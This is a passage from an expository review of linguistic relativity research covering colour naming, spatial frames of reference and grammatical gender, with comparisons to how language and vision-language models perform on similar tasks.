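| Gemma-2 2B | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
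| PaliGemma2 3B (text and images) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn an arrangement of colours that is partly shared between languages but reflects how people talk about colour more than how colours look. They think the later layers discard similarities between colours because those layers prepare the model to predict the next word. Exactly how close navy is to royal blue is of little use in predicting the word "navy".

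The low match with CIELAB is less damaging to the earlier findings than it seems. Some of the descriptions, such as the French *petite amie* (girlfriend), contain so little information about colour that a person couldn't guess the shade either. The best match was between 0.31 and 0.41 for English descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "bright red", compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for the others. A model can also contain colour information despite a low match. A simple classifier applied to one layer of Mistral could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy.

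The match between languages may also come partly from shared vocabulary rather than a shared idea of colour. European languages share many spellings and pieces of words, such as "rose" and *rosa*, and the match was usually highest in the embeddings, before the model had processed the words together. Agreement in the later layers would be better evidence for a shared idea, but the models varied widely there.

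Models that take images as input can at least receive the colour itself. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on Berlin and Kay's 330 chips. On the 111 most typical colours, the models gave the same name as people 83% to 100% of the time. On the full set, they agreed only 64% to 83% of the time with formulas that predict human naming. The language model inside the system also affected the names, independently of how the system processed the image. Like Berlin and Kay's study, this one tested naming. A closer parallel to the Russian blues experiment would test whether such a system makes fewer mistakes in matching two blues when its language has a word for each.

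### Giving a network colour words

In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues (2026) used an artificial network to do the equivalent of raising the same child twice, once with one word for blue and once with two. The network imitates 12 areas of the human brain, including areas for vision, hearing and speech, and is not a language model. Each area has 625 excitatory cells and as many inhibitory ones. Connections between cells that are active together become stronger, as they do in the brain.

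The researchers first exposed the network to two blues, two greens and several word sounds separately, like a baby who sees colours and babbles but doesn't yet connect the two. Then they copied the network. One copy learned a single word for both blues, as in English, and the other learned a different word for each, as in Russian. Both copies learned one word for the two greens. The researchers repeated this with networks that had different random starting points.

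Afterwards, the two blues produced more distinct activity in the Russian copies than in the English copies, with average differences of 11.93 and 7.92 respectively. The greens, which had one name in both languages, differed by about 7 in both groups. Because the copies had been identical before they learned the words, the words must have caused the difference between the Russian and English copies.

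Much of that difference is unsurprising because the totals include the language areas, where a network that has learned two words for two blues will activate two different words. The visual areas are more relevant to perception, and the effect there was much smaller. The difference between the blues in those areas was 7.27 before the network learned any words, 7.62 after it learned two words, and 7.02 after it learned one word for both. Learning one word also increased the number of cells in the visual areas that responded to both blues from about 5 to 14, while learning two words left the number almost unchanged.

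This shows that words could change activity in visual areas through ordinary learning, but not that they do so in people. Tomasello and colleagues represented each shade as a pattern of active cells, rather than giving the network actual colours as input, and chose how much the patterns for similar shades overlapped.

The researchers compared the network with human brains using a 2009 study by Guillaume Thierry and colleagues. Greek, like Russian, has two words for blue, and the study found that Greek speakers, but not English speakers, had a stronger electrical brain response to an unexpected change of blue than to a change of green. The Russian copies of the network likewise responded more distinctly to the blues than to the greens, while in the English copies the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

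But the Greek result is in dispute. Martinovic and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the effect was small and that such studies leave researchers a lot of freedom to choose which electrodes and moments to analyse. *Cognition does not automatically influence perception* (Martinovic, Delov and colleagues, 2026) reports from several new experiments that early brain responses of this kind reflect physical features of the colours, such as hue, saturation and contrast. If this is right, the network reproduces a difference that, in people, doesn't come from language.

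Words permanently changed the connections between the network's cells, whereas the Russian speakers in the 2007 study lost their advantage when they rehearsed digits. These findings are compatible if the changed connections have an effect only while the word areas are active. Researchers could test this by silencing the network's word areas while it responds to the two blues.

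## Languages that describe space by compass direction

The disputed effects in the colour experiments amount to about a tenth of a second. In experiments on space, speakers of different languages gave opposite answers on the same simple task, and researchers dispute what caused the difference.

A frame of reference is a system for describing where something is. Suppose an observer is looking north at a parked car that faces east, and a ball lies by the car's front bumper. The observer can describe the ball's location in three ways. The table shows how each description changes if the observer or the car moves but the ball stays where it is.

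| Frame of reference | Where is the ball? | After the observer walks to the other side of the car | After the car turns to face west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative (uses the viewer's position) | to the right of the car | to the left of the car | to the right of the car |
| Intrinsic (uses the object's own parts) | in front of the car | in front of the car | behind the car |
| Absolute (uses fixed directions) | east of the car | east of the car | east of the car |

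English speakers use all three frames, but they mostly reserve the absolute frame for long distances and would hardly ever describe a spoon as north-east of a teacup.

Several languages don't describe space in the way many philosophers and psychologists expected. These scholars assumed that people everywhere divide up space by their own bodies. *Semantic Typology and Spatial Conceptualization* (Pederson, Danziger and colleagues, 1998) traces the idea to Immanuel Kant and quotes the psychologist Herbert Clark, who predicted in 1973 that this way of perceiving space should shape every language.

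Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, in far north Queensland, rely on four words that Haviland (1998), in *Guugu Yimithirr Cardinal Directions*, compares to north, south, east and west. To say that a man is standing in front of a tree, they give his compass direction from the tree. About one word in ten in their conversation is a direction term, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, and the accompanying gestures are accurate to within a few degrees. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *I don’t like the look of that fellow to your south-west* describes a test in which speakers travelling through dense bush pointed to places they knew. Over 120 trials they were off by less than 4%, or about 14 degrees if the figure means 4% of a full circle.

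Tzeltal is a Mayan language with about 15,000 speakers in Tenejapa, in southern Mexico. The land there slopes down from south to north, and speakers call the more southerly of two objects the "uphill" one, even on flat ground. They use a single term for both east and west. A speaker of Gurindji, a language of Australia's Northern Territory, might warn someone about a fly on their "west shoulder".

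These languages are not typical even of their own regions. Many Australian languages combine several systems, and Murrinhpatha has no compass terms at all.

### The animals in a row

The linguist Stephen Levinson and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in the Netherlands wanted to know whether people who talk about space differently also remember it differently. Pederson, Levinson and their colleagues studied 13 language communities from ten language families.

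They first established how people talk. Two speakers sat side by side with a screen between them, each with the same 12 photographs in a different order. One described a photograph, such as a man standing beside a tree, and the other had to find it.

The memory task used toy animals and went as follows:

1. The participant studies three animals standing in a line on a table, all facing north, which is to the participant's right.
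2. The experimenter removes the animals. After a short delay, the participant turns 180 degrees to face an empty table.
3. The experimenter hands over the animals in random order and asks the participant to make the row the same as before.

Someone who remembers the row in the relative frame will make the animals face right again, which is now south, while someone who uses the absolute frame will make them face north, which is now left. The intrinsic frame fits both answers, because the lion is in front of the dog either way.

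Most Tzeltal speakers kept the animals facing the same compass direction, while most Dutch speakers kept them facing the same side of the speaker's own body. Speakers of Longgu, from the Solomon Islands, and of the Arandic languages of Australia answered like the Tzeltal speakers, and Japanese speakers answered like the Dutch speakers.

Pederson and colleagues measured speech and memory separately and concluded that the two are reliably correlated. But the correlation does not show whether language shapes memory, and both answers to the memory task are correct.

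### Li and Gleitman's objection

Li and Gleitman (2002), in *Turning the tables*, noticed that the Tzeltal speakers had done the task outdoors on their hill, near a large house, while the Dutch speakers had done it in a laboratory. Perhaps people use whatever landmarks they can see, and the Dutch speakers had none in view.

To test this, Li and Gleitman kept the language the same and changed the surroundings. All their participants were English-speaking students at the University of Pennsylvania. A separate group of eight students had already described photographs like those in the original study, using the relative frame 82% of the time, the intrinsic frame 18% of the time, and never the absolute frame.

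In some conditions, the researchers changed what the students could see around them. In others, they put a toy pair of kissing ducks at one end of each table and never mentioned it.

| Condition | Students | How they rebuilt the row |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors, blinds down | 10 | mostly relative |
| Indoors, blinds up, library visible | 10 | about half relative, half absolute |
| Outdoors among buildings | 20 | about half relative, half absolute |
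| Ducks on the student's right at both tables | 20 | like the Dutch speakers |
| Ducks at the south end of both tables | 20 | like the Tzeltal speakers |

The difference between the outdoor group and the group with the blinds down was statistically significant. The effect of raising the blinds fell just short of significance (P = 0.056), which is unsurprising with ten students in each group.

Li and Gleitman also cite experiments on infants by Linda Acredolo and a colleague. Nine-month-olds learned that something interesting would appear on one side of a table, and were then turned around. In a bare laboratory or an unfamiliar office, most reached towards the same side of their body as before, but at home most reached towards the correct place. Since these infants couldn't yet talk, language can't explain the difference.

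Li and Gleitman also suggest that the language groups differ because "make it the same" is ambiguous. Participants have to guess what the experimenter means, and a reasonable guess depends on how people around them usually talk about space. If so, the participants' language affects how they interpret an instruction, but not how they are able to think. In support of this, only 20% of the students with the blinds down asked which kind of "same" the experimenter wanted, compared with 70% of those who could see landmarks.

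The speakers who preferred the absolute frame also lived in small, close-knit communities and had less schooling. Eric Pederson tried to separate language from culture by comparing two groups of Tamil speakers in India, one of which usually used absolute terms and the other relative ones. The groups didn't differ reliably in the animal task, though they did in another spatial task. But the group that used relative terms was also more urban, so that difference may not have been due to language.

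### The reply

Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002), in *Returning the tables*, replied that Li and Gleitman had misread their own results because they failed to distinguish the absolute frame of reference from the intrinsic one. A student who remembers that the animals were facing the ducks is using a nearby object as a guide and doesn't need to know where south is.

This reply is convincing about the ducks. A rule of keeping the animals facing the same way in relation to the ducks produces the Dutch answer when the ducks are on the right and the Tzeltal answer when they are to the south. The students may have followed that rule in both conditions without ever switching between the relative and absolute frames. A quarter turn instead of a half turn would help to separate the possibilities, because the ducks' end of the table need not lie in the original compass direction.

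The outdoor result is harder to dismiss. Students might have used the buildings the way they used the ducks, but Tzeltal speakers could have used the house near them that way too. Levinson and colleagues ran further experiments and still thought the most plausible explanation was that different languages lead people to represent space differently. But new experiments on students can't change the fact that the groups in the original comparison differed in schooling and way of life as well as language.

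### A preference or a limit?

Whichever explanation is right, the animal task shows only which strategy people choose. To find out what they can do, an experimenter needs a task with one correct answer.

In 2011 Li, Gleitman, Linda Abarbanell and Anna Papafragou gave Tzeltal speakers tasks of this kind. Some required them to track a location relative to their own bodies, a relation their language does not usually express. They solved these easily and generally did better on them than on tasks that matched their language. This is strong evidence against linguistic determinism, because it shows that people who rarely or never say "to the left of the tree" can still remember that something was on their left.

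An experiment with Dutch children and children who speak Hai//om, a Namibian language that favours the absolute frame, produced results that fit universalism less well. The children had trouble switching when researchers told them to use the strategy they didn't normally use, and they made more mistakes. So the preference can come with a difference in skill, at least in some tasks. This is compatible with linguistic relativity, but the children also differed in many ways besides language.

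When speakers of Kuuk Thaayorre, another Australian language, put pictures in order from earliest to latest, they lay them out from east to west, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities. They have to know which way they are facing to do this, so they evidently keep track of it even when nobody has asked them about directions. English speakers lay the pictures out from left to right and Hebrew speakers from right to left, the direction in which each group reads. They seem to have got this habit from writing, which again makes it difficult to attribute such habits to spoken language alone.

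People may also be silently using words during these tasks. Feinmann (2019), in *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain*, argues that such tasks can't establish a lasting effect of language unless the experimenter also disrupts inner speech with a verbal task. Li and Gleitman's students had 30 seconds between seeing the row and rebuilding it, long enough to repeat "lion, dog, rabbit, facing left" many times. If verbal interference removed the difference between Dutch and Tzeltal speakers, as it removed the Russian speakers' advantage in distinguishing blues, language would still have an effect, but a more temporary one than Levinson proposes.

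### Gurindji and the sense of direction

The Gurindji community offers a natural experiment because its language is changing. Meakins and Algy report in *Interpreting variation in Gurindji children’s expression of spatial relations* that young adults and children in the town of Kalkaringi now grow up speaking Gurindji Kriol, a new variety that arose from language contact. Many Gurindji people have also learned the English words for left and right. If language drives spatial thinking, their answers in rotation tasks should have changed too.

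*Bilingualism, language shift and the corresponding expansion of spatial cognitive systems* tested this prediction. The only significant difference was that people with a tertiary education gave more relative answers than people without one, which the researchers attributed to greater exposure to English and to reading and writing. Some younger, highly literate speakers used left and right when they talked but kept to the absolute frame in nonverbal tasks. So a change in how people talk about space doesn't quickly change how they remember it. Memory may take longer to change, or people may learn their strategy in childhood from other people's habits. The result for education could equally support Li and Gleitman's view that schooling matters.

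The sun helps explain how people keep track of direction so well. A talk abstract from the University of Zurich (2023) describes the Gurindji mental map as anchored in the sun's path but active at any time of day. The abstract also makes the more surprising claim that some Gurindji people can consciously feel the Earth's magnetic field.

The idea came from earlier work on brain activity by Joseph Kirschvink and his colleagues. As FQxI's *Cross-Linguistic EEG Comparisons on the use of Geomagnetic Cues* explains, small rotations of a magnetic field reduced one type of brain wave by up to 50%, but none of the participants noticed. All of them spoke languages that use left and right. Kirschvink, Shinsuke Shimojo and the linguist Felicity Meakins therefore proposed to test Gurindji speakers, who might have learned to use a signal that other people ignore.

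*Is magnetoreception experience-dependent in humans?* (Kısa, Stengelin and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 report by Meakins that Gurindji people could locate a hidden magnet and an American control group could not. Kısa and colleagues tried a similar test with Hai//om speakers, who also think in terms of fixed directions. The Hai//om speakers did no better than chance.

This counts against the idea that using the absolute frame is enough to activate a magnetic sense. The Gurindji might have other relevant experience, or the original result might not hold up. The experiment seems to be known mainly from talks, so it is hard to judge. The case for linguistic relativity doesn't depend on it, since people can learn to monitor the sun and the landscape without any unusual sense.

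### How vision-language models describe a scene

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so researchers can show it a scene and ask where things are. In *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced COMFORT, a test of this kind, to find out which frame of reference a model adopts when a question is ambiguous and whether its choice depends on the language.

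They made simple computer-generated 3D scenes. In one set, a red ball moved around a blue ball in steps of 10 degrees, giving 36 images per circle. In the other, a basketball moved around an object with a front, such as a car, a horse or a sofa, while a person stood nearby facing another way. The answer to a question like "Is the basketball to the right of the car?" could then depend on whether the viewpoint was the camera's, the person's or the car's. Some questions specified a viewpoint and others left it open.

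To see which interpretation a model was using, the researchers looked at the probability it gave to "yes" as the ball moved. They compared this, after rescaling, with an ideal curve,

$$\lambda(\theta) = \frac{\cos\theta + 1}{2},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the ball's position and the direction in the question. The curve is 1 when the ball lies exactly in that direction, 0.5 when it is at a right angle to it and 0 when it is on the opposite side. Each interpretation puts "right" or "in front" in a different place, so the one with the smallest average error is the model's apparent preference.

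Six of the nine models preferred the camera's viewpoint, as English speakers usually do, and the other three had no clear preference. The models were much less flexible than people. When the question specified the viewpoint of the car or the person, even the strongest models got about half the answers right, the same as guessing.

Lee and colleagues then tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, in 109 languages. Languages that use the relative frame can differ on which side of a ball is its "front". For English speakers, the front is the side nearest the viewer, and left and right are the viewer's own. Hausa speakers in West Africa usually call the far side the front, as if the ball faced the same way they do. The Tamil convention treats the ball like a person facing the viewer, so the near side is the front and the ball's left is on the viewer's right.

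GPT-4o followed the English convention in all three languages. In the table, a lower error means a closer match.

| Convention | Error in English | Error in Tamil | Error in Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.8 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Tamil | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| Hausa | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.0 |

In nearly all the other languages, GPT-4o also tended to use the relative frame. In a few languages with little text online, such as Konkani and Amharic, its answers were close to random.

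The result is good evidence that GPT-4o had not learned the Hausa and Tamil conventions, but the test has some weaknesses. The researchers translated their questions by machine, which could have brought English phrasing into the other languages. They also used the scenes with cars and other objects for this comparison, although the conventions differ most clearly for objects without a front, such as balls. They left out the absolute frame because it creates little ambiguity, so the test can't show how a model would handle Guugu Yimithirr.

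Lee and colleagues suspect that the training data is responsible, since developers often train multilingual models on image captions translated from English. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) likewise reports that most such models and tests derive from English ones. A similar influence occurs in people. In a 2014 study by Jürgen Bohnemeyer and others, which Lee and colleagues cite, speakers of Indigenous languages who knew more Spanish were more likely to follow the Spanish convention, even in their own language.

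Newer studies still find some of these problems. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AlloEgo-VLM*, found that existing models still default to the observer's viewpoint, and cite scores of 36% to 48% for three openly available models on questions that required another viewpoint. Their extra training improved performance, which suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from a lack of suitable examples. Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*, tested words such as "this" and "that" in four languages and found that models chose between them differently from people, especially when the choice depended on distance. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of 109 languages with a newer model, so current models may follow Hausa and Tamil conventions better than GPT-4o did.

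### Why GPT-4o is not a counterexample

Linguistic relativity predicts that a language affects how people think about space if they habitually follow its spatial conventions. GPT-4o can write Hausa, but it interpreted a scene as an English speaker would instead of following the Hausa convention, so its behavior doesn't refute the theory. The same would be true of a person who learned Hausa from a phrasebook and kept using "front" in the English way.

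Even a model that used every direction word correctly would lack the experience that is supposed to produce the effect. Guugu Yimithirr speakers can't describe where a cup is without knowing which way is north. They do this many times a day, including in places they have never described before, and other people will notice if they get it wrong. A model can learn from text that "north" is the opposite of "south", and from captioned photographs which side of a tree the writer called north. It doesn't have to keep track of north as a speaker does when walking through the bush, turning around or talking to someone facing the other way.

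## Grammatical gender and ideas about objects

Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr have to keep track of where north is, while speakers of German have to keep track of grammatical gender, which seems to exist only in their language. The German word for bridge, *Brücke*, is feminine, although bridges have no sex. If German speakers thought of bridges as womanly for this reason, it would be good evidence for linguistic relativity, because differences in schooling or landscape, which might otherwise explain how people think, are unlikely to match the genders of two languages noun by noun.

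Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes, and other words in the sentence have to agree with the noun's class. "The delicate fork" is *die zierliche Gabel* in German, where forks are feminine, and *el tenedor delicado* in Spanish, where they are masculine. Danish has two genders, neither masculine nor feminine, and some varieties of Fula, a West African language, have about 20. The gender of words for people usually follows the person's sex, but the gender of words for objects often looks arbitrary. Spanish puts *mesa* (table) in the same class as *mujer* (woman), and the sun is feminine in German, masculine in Spanish and neuter in Russian.

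### Keys and bridges

The psychologist Lera Boroditsky and her colleagues made the modern case that these classes affect thought. In *Sex, Syntax, and Semantics* (2000), Boroditsky and Schmidt taught Spanish and German speakers a first name, such as Patrick or Patricia, for each of 24 objects whose nouns had opposite genders in the two languages. Both groups remembered a name better when its sex matched the noun's gender in their own language.

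In the best-known experiment, from 2003, Boroditsky, Lauren Schmidt and Webb Phillips gave German and Spanish speakers 24 object names and asked for the first three adjectives that came to mind. They ran the task in English, whose nouns have no gender, so the words themselves did not indicate the objects' genders. The word for "key" is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish. German speakers reportedly described keys as hard, heavy and jagged, while Spanish speakers described them as golden, intricate and lovely. The word for "bridge" is feminine in German and masculine in Spanish, and German speakers chose adjectives like "elegant" while Spanish speakers chose ones like "strong".

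The researchers published only a summary of the study, in a book chapter, so nobody could examine the methods and data in the usual way. The result became famous anyway, and its details changed in retelling. *What's in a Word*, an article that quotes Boroditsky on the power of "a small fluke of grammar", describes the speakers whose word for "bridge" is masculine as French, not Spanish. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, a review from 2025, still presents the bridge result as evidence that grammatical gender influences perception.

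Evidence from art is better documented. In 2011 Edward Segel and Boroditsky found that when European artists painted an abstract idea as a person, the figure's sex matched the noun's gender in the artist's language 78% of the time. German painters tend to show death as a man and Russian painters as a woman. But an artist who paints death as a person usually has to give it a sex, and grammar is a convenient guide, so the match doesn't show that the artist thinks of death as male or female at other times. English grammar doesn't guide this choice, but English speakers who personify the sun and moon usually make the sun male and the moon female. Yet when other English speakers rated the two words on a scale from very feminine to very masculine, both ratings were close to neutral, and "moon" was rated slightly less feminine than "sun".

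### Attempts to repeat the experiments

Mickan, Schiefke and Stefanowitsch (2014), in *Key is a llave is a Schlüssel*, tried to reproduce the adjective experiment with a word association task like the original and a primed lexical decision task. In the second task, people see a noun and then decide as quickly as they can whether a string of letters is a word. If *Brücke* brings femininity to mind, German speakers should recognise a stereotypically feminine adjective faster after seeing that noun. Neither task showed the effect. Mickan and colleagues concluded that the original result was either a fluke or due to some undocumented detail of the procedure. They left open whether people ever associate grammatical gender with biological sex, since other published results vary widely.

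In a companion study, *Can Quirks of Grammar Affect the Way You Think?*, Phillips and Boroditsky (2003) asked German and Spanish speakers how similar pictures of objects were to pictures of men and women. They reported that speakers rated objects as more similar to people whose sex matched the noun's grammatical gender. This is close to a non-linguistic test, but a strange one, because the question of how much a key resembles a woman has no correct answer. In 2022, Elpers, Jensen and Holmes repeated the study with large samples of bilinguals and methods they had fixed in advance, and found no evidence of an effect.

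One part of the picture study did replicate. English speakers learned an invented language with two articles, *sou* and *oos*. One article was used for men and some of the objects, and the other for women and the rest of the objects. Afterwards, participants tended to group objects with the sex that shared their article. Elpers and colleagues thought the participants had guessed what the experimenters wanted, because some participants said they had.

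*A conceptual replication of an implicit test of grammatical gender effects* (Mahajan and Durgin, 2025) revisits a 1993 study by Konishi, who asked German and Spanish speakers to rate nouns on scales such as weak to strong and small to large. These scales measure what psychologists call potency, which people tend to associate with men. Konishi reported that speakers rated masculine nouns as more potent. The measure was clever because participants could rate the nouns without realising that the study was about gender.

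To avoid choosing favourable words, Mahajan and Durgin let an algorithm search the 4,000 most frequent English nouns for those with opposite genders in German and Spanish. After they removed a few unsuitable words, 82 remained. They recruited 120 native speakers of German and 120 of Spanish to rate the nouns in English, and kept the 194 whose ratings suggested they were paying attention. These speakers rated nouns that were masculine in their native language slightly lower on potency, the opposite of what Konishi had found, though the difference could be due to chance. The odds against Konishi's hypothesis were 24.5 to 1. Neither the German nor the Spanish speakers' ratings differed significantly from those of another 120 people, who spoke only English.

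In their second experiment, the researchers tested whether gender matters only when people are using the language that has it. They recruited another 360 people to rate the nouns in German or Spanish, on almost exactly the same scales as Konishi's, and kept 313 of them in the analysis. Half rated the words for "man" and "woman" first, which should have made them more likely to think about gender. The researchers still found no effect, with odds of 8 to 1 against one. For the 28 nouns that Konishi had also used, the odds were 4.3 to 1 against an effect.

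The second experiment differed somewhat from Konishi's. Konishi tested students in Germany and Mexico, while the new participants were adults in Germany and Spain, nearly all of whom also knew English. The researchers also showed the nouns without articles, which Konishi may have included. But if the effect appears only when people see *la* or *der* before the noun, it comes from reading the article and is hardly a lasting difference in what they think a key is like.

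At least one recent result is positive. Flint and Ivanova (2024), in *Testing a Distributional Account of Grammatical Gender Effects on Semantic Gender Perception*, showed people a noun and two adjectives, one associated with men and one with women, and asked which they would use to describe the noun. The analysis included 140 English speakers, 149 Spanish speakers and 143 German speakers, each tested in their own language. The 36 nouns all had opposite genders in Spanish and German. Spanish speakers chose the adjective that matched the noun's gender more often than chance. German speakers showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

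The choice of adjectives makes the Spanish result hard to interpret. The Spanish list included *masculino* and *femenino*, which are also the Spanish names for the two grammatical genders, and at least one of them appeared in 11 of the 36 pairs of adjectives. Someone who chooses *femenina* for *llave* (key) may just be naming its grammatical gender. The German list had *fraulich* (womanly) and *männisch* (mannish), which aren't grammatical terms. This could account for some of the difference between the two languages, although Gabriella Vigliocco and colleagues had suggested earlier that gender effects may be stronger in some languages.

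In 2019 Samuel, Cole and Eacott reviewed 43 pieces of experimental research on the subject and concluded that the influence of grammatical gender is "strongly task- and context-dependent". Researchers on both sides now cite this review. *Across-language masculinity of oceans and femininity of guitars* uses it to explain why some replications failed, but maintains that gender does shape perception. If the effect does depend on context, it matters which contexts produce it. Naming a figure, painting it or choosing an adjective for a Spanish noun all give people a reason to use grammatical gender. The effect is weakest in tasks where the speaker has no use for the noun's gender, and those tasks are the most important test of linguistic relativity.

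### Gender and adjectives in ordinary writing

Laboratory experiments involve a few dozen nouns and a few hundred people at most. If German speakers thought of bridges as elegant, they might also describe them that way in the millions of sentences written outside experiments. In *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns*, Williams, Cotterell and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in Wikipedia articles in German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

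They collected the adjectives that writers used with each noun and reduced every adjective to its dictionary form. Without this step the result would have been worthless, because Spanish writers put *pequeña* (small) with feminine nouns and *pequeño* with masculine ones, so the ending alone gives the gender away. The researchers then calculated the mutual information between gender ($G$) and adjective ($A$), which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

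$$\mathrm{MI}(G;A)=\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P(g,a)\,\log_2\frac{P(g,a)}{P(g)\,P(a)}.$$

If writers use an adjective equally readily with every gender, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the adjective adds nothing to the total. In a language with two genders, the total can't exceed 1 bit, the information in one fair coin toss.

For inanimate nouns, the total ranged from 0.023 bits in Polish to 0.066 in Spanish. These values are small, but they weren't due to chance. When Williams and colleagues shuffled the genders among the nouns 10,000 times, in each of the six languages fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced a higher value. Gender was also related to the verbs used with a noun. As a check, the researchers looked for a link between a noun's gender and whether it was singular or plural, and found none.

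Katharina Kann's earlier study, *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (2019), also removed the traces of agreement from its texts, but found no evidence that a noun's embedding was related to its gender. The two methods differ, and the link in Wikipedia is weak enough that a less sensitive test could miss it.

Williams and colleagues noted that they hadn't examined which adjectives went with which gender, so they couldn't tell whether stereotypes about men and women were involved. They also said they couldn't tell what caused the link, because mutual information is the same in both directions.

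### Meaning as a common cause

A link between gender and adjectives can arise even if gender doesn't influence how anyone thinks, because a noun's meaning affects both its gender and the adjectives used with it. In Spanish, the names of many fruits are feminine and the names of the trees they grow on are masculine. For example, *naranja* is an orange and *naranjo* an orange tree, and *cereza* is a cherry and *cerezo* a cherry tree. Writers describe fruit as ripe and juicy and trees as tall, so the word for "ripe" will appear mostly with feminine nouns.

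Stańczak, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, drew this as a graph connecting a noun's meaning, its gender and the adjectives people use with it. Arrows run from meaning to gender, because genders are not completely arbitrary, and from meaning to adjectives. The dispute is over whether a third arrow runs from gender to adjectives, that is, whether writers would have used different adjectives with a noun if it had kept its meaning but had a different gender.

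To estimate this, Stańczak and colleagues used a standard formula from the theory of causation,

$$P(a \mid do(G=g))=\sum_{n}P(a\mid g,n)\,P(n),$$

where $n$ is a noun's meaning. The notation $do(G=g)$ means that every noun is given gender $g$, whatever gender it really has.

Suppose a language has 100 nouns for fruits and 100 for trees, and "ripe" makes up 20% of the adjectives used with fruit nouns and none of those used with tree nouns, regardless of gender. If 90 of the fruit nouns and 10 of the tree nouns are feminine and the rest are masculine, "ripe" will make up 18% of the adjectives for feminine nouns and 2% of those for masculine ones. The difference arises because most of the feminine nouns are fruits, though it looks like a strong effect of gender. If all 200 nouns were feminine, or all were masculine, the figure would be 10% either way.

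The researchers applied the formula to Wikipedia in five languages, using about 800 to 950 common inanimate nouns in each. They made two numerical descriptions of each noun's meaning, both meant to exclude information about its gender and the adjectives used with it. One came from the words around the noun, with all adjectives and endings removed. The other came from WordNet, a kind of thesaurus that records, for example, that one thing is a type or a part of another. The table shows the mutual information between gender and adjectives, in bits, before and after they controlled for meaning.

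| Language | Text, before | Text, after | WordNet, before | WordNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.526 | 0.00012 | 0.412 | 0.00002 |
| Hebrew | 0.331 | 0.00080 | 0.423 | 0.00001 |
| Polish | 0.545 | 0.00017 | 0.533 | under 0.00001 |
| Portuguese | 0.413 | 0.00017 | 0.414 | 0.00009 |
| Spanish | 0.238 | 0.00005 | 0.418 | 0.00001 |

The starting values are much higher than in the earlier study, but that study used other data and discarded rare adjectives, so the two sets aren't comparable. The important result is the drop in every language to a link hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the original. The remaining link still differs statistically from what the method gives with shuffled genders.

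I would expect a defender of Boroditsky to object to the graph itself.

It has no arrow from gender to meaning, yet she claims that gender changes what a key or a bridge means to a speaker. If it does, the change could show in the words around the noun, and controlling for those words would remove the effect the researchers were looking for. The WordNet figures are a good answer to this, since a thesaurus is unlikely to record a feeling that bridges are elegant. But the WordNet descriptions were crude, and their correlation with people's judgements of word similarity was only 0.09 in Polish and 0.36 in German.

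The method also has a limit that a better thesaurus would not remove. Hardly any noun occurs with both genders, so the method has to estimate how writers would describe a masculine *llave* from masculine nouns with similar meanings. Stańczak and colleagues add that gender may still matter for some groups of nouns, or in more colloquial writing than Wikipedia. Even so, the link between gender and adjectives in text no longer counts as evidence for the claim about keys and bridges, because meaning alone can produce it.

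### The adjective task with language models

In *What an Elegant Bridge*, Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024) gave the adjective task to two small language models, Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B. They took masculine and feminine nouns from ten languages and had the models describe each noun 50 times in its language. They then translated the adjectives into English, which removed the gendered endings, and trained a classifier to predict each noun's gender from its adjectives. They held back a tenth of the nouns for testing.

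They also trained the classifier on nine languages and tested it on the tenth. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. Some languages have many more nouns of one gender than the other, so each figure is the average of the accuracy for masculine nouns and the accuracy for feminine nouns. Guessing would score 50%.

| Language | Trained on the same language | Trained on the other nine |
|---|---|---|
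| Bulgarian | 67.9% | 62.1% |
| Czech | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| French | 56.3% | 53.8% |
| German | 61.1% | 59.6% |
| Greek | 70.2% | 61.6% |
| Hindi | 54.4% | 49.1% |
| Italian | 63.7% | 58.6% |
| Latvian | 62.5% | 55.5% |
| Portuguese | 61.4% | 62.7% |
| Spanish | 63.8% | 58.4% |

The adjectives contain some information about gender, and some of it carries over to a language the classifier wasn't trained on. Hindi is the clearest exception. Llama2-7B gave similar results overall. Leaving out words for people hardly changed the average accuracy within a language, so those words don't explain the pattern.

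Mihaylov and Shtedritski conclude that the models have similar biases in different languages. A simpler explanation is that the languages give nouns similar genders. All ten are Indo-European, and four descend from Latin. The word for "key" is feminine in Spanish (*llave*), Portuguese (*chave*), Italian (*chiave*) and French (*clé*). A classifier that has learned from three of these languages that small metal objects for opening doors are feminine will get the fourth right, even without any association between keys and femininity. The researchers also chose nouns whose English translations appeared on a list of common German or Spanish words, so the same objects are likely to recur across languages.

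They didn't control for meaning, so the common cause that explains the link in Wikipedia could also explain this one. They did check whether the classifier's guesses matched the genders that English speakers imagine for objects, as they should if it had picked up on stereotypes. The guesses matched only 55% of the time for Mistral-7B and 65% for Llama2-7B, where chance would again give about 50%.

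### Why a model can show an effect that people don't

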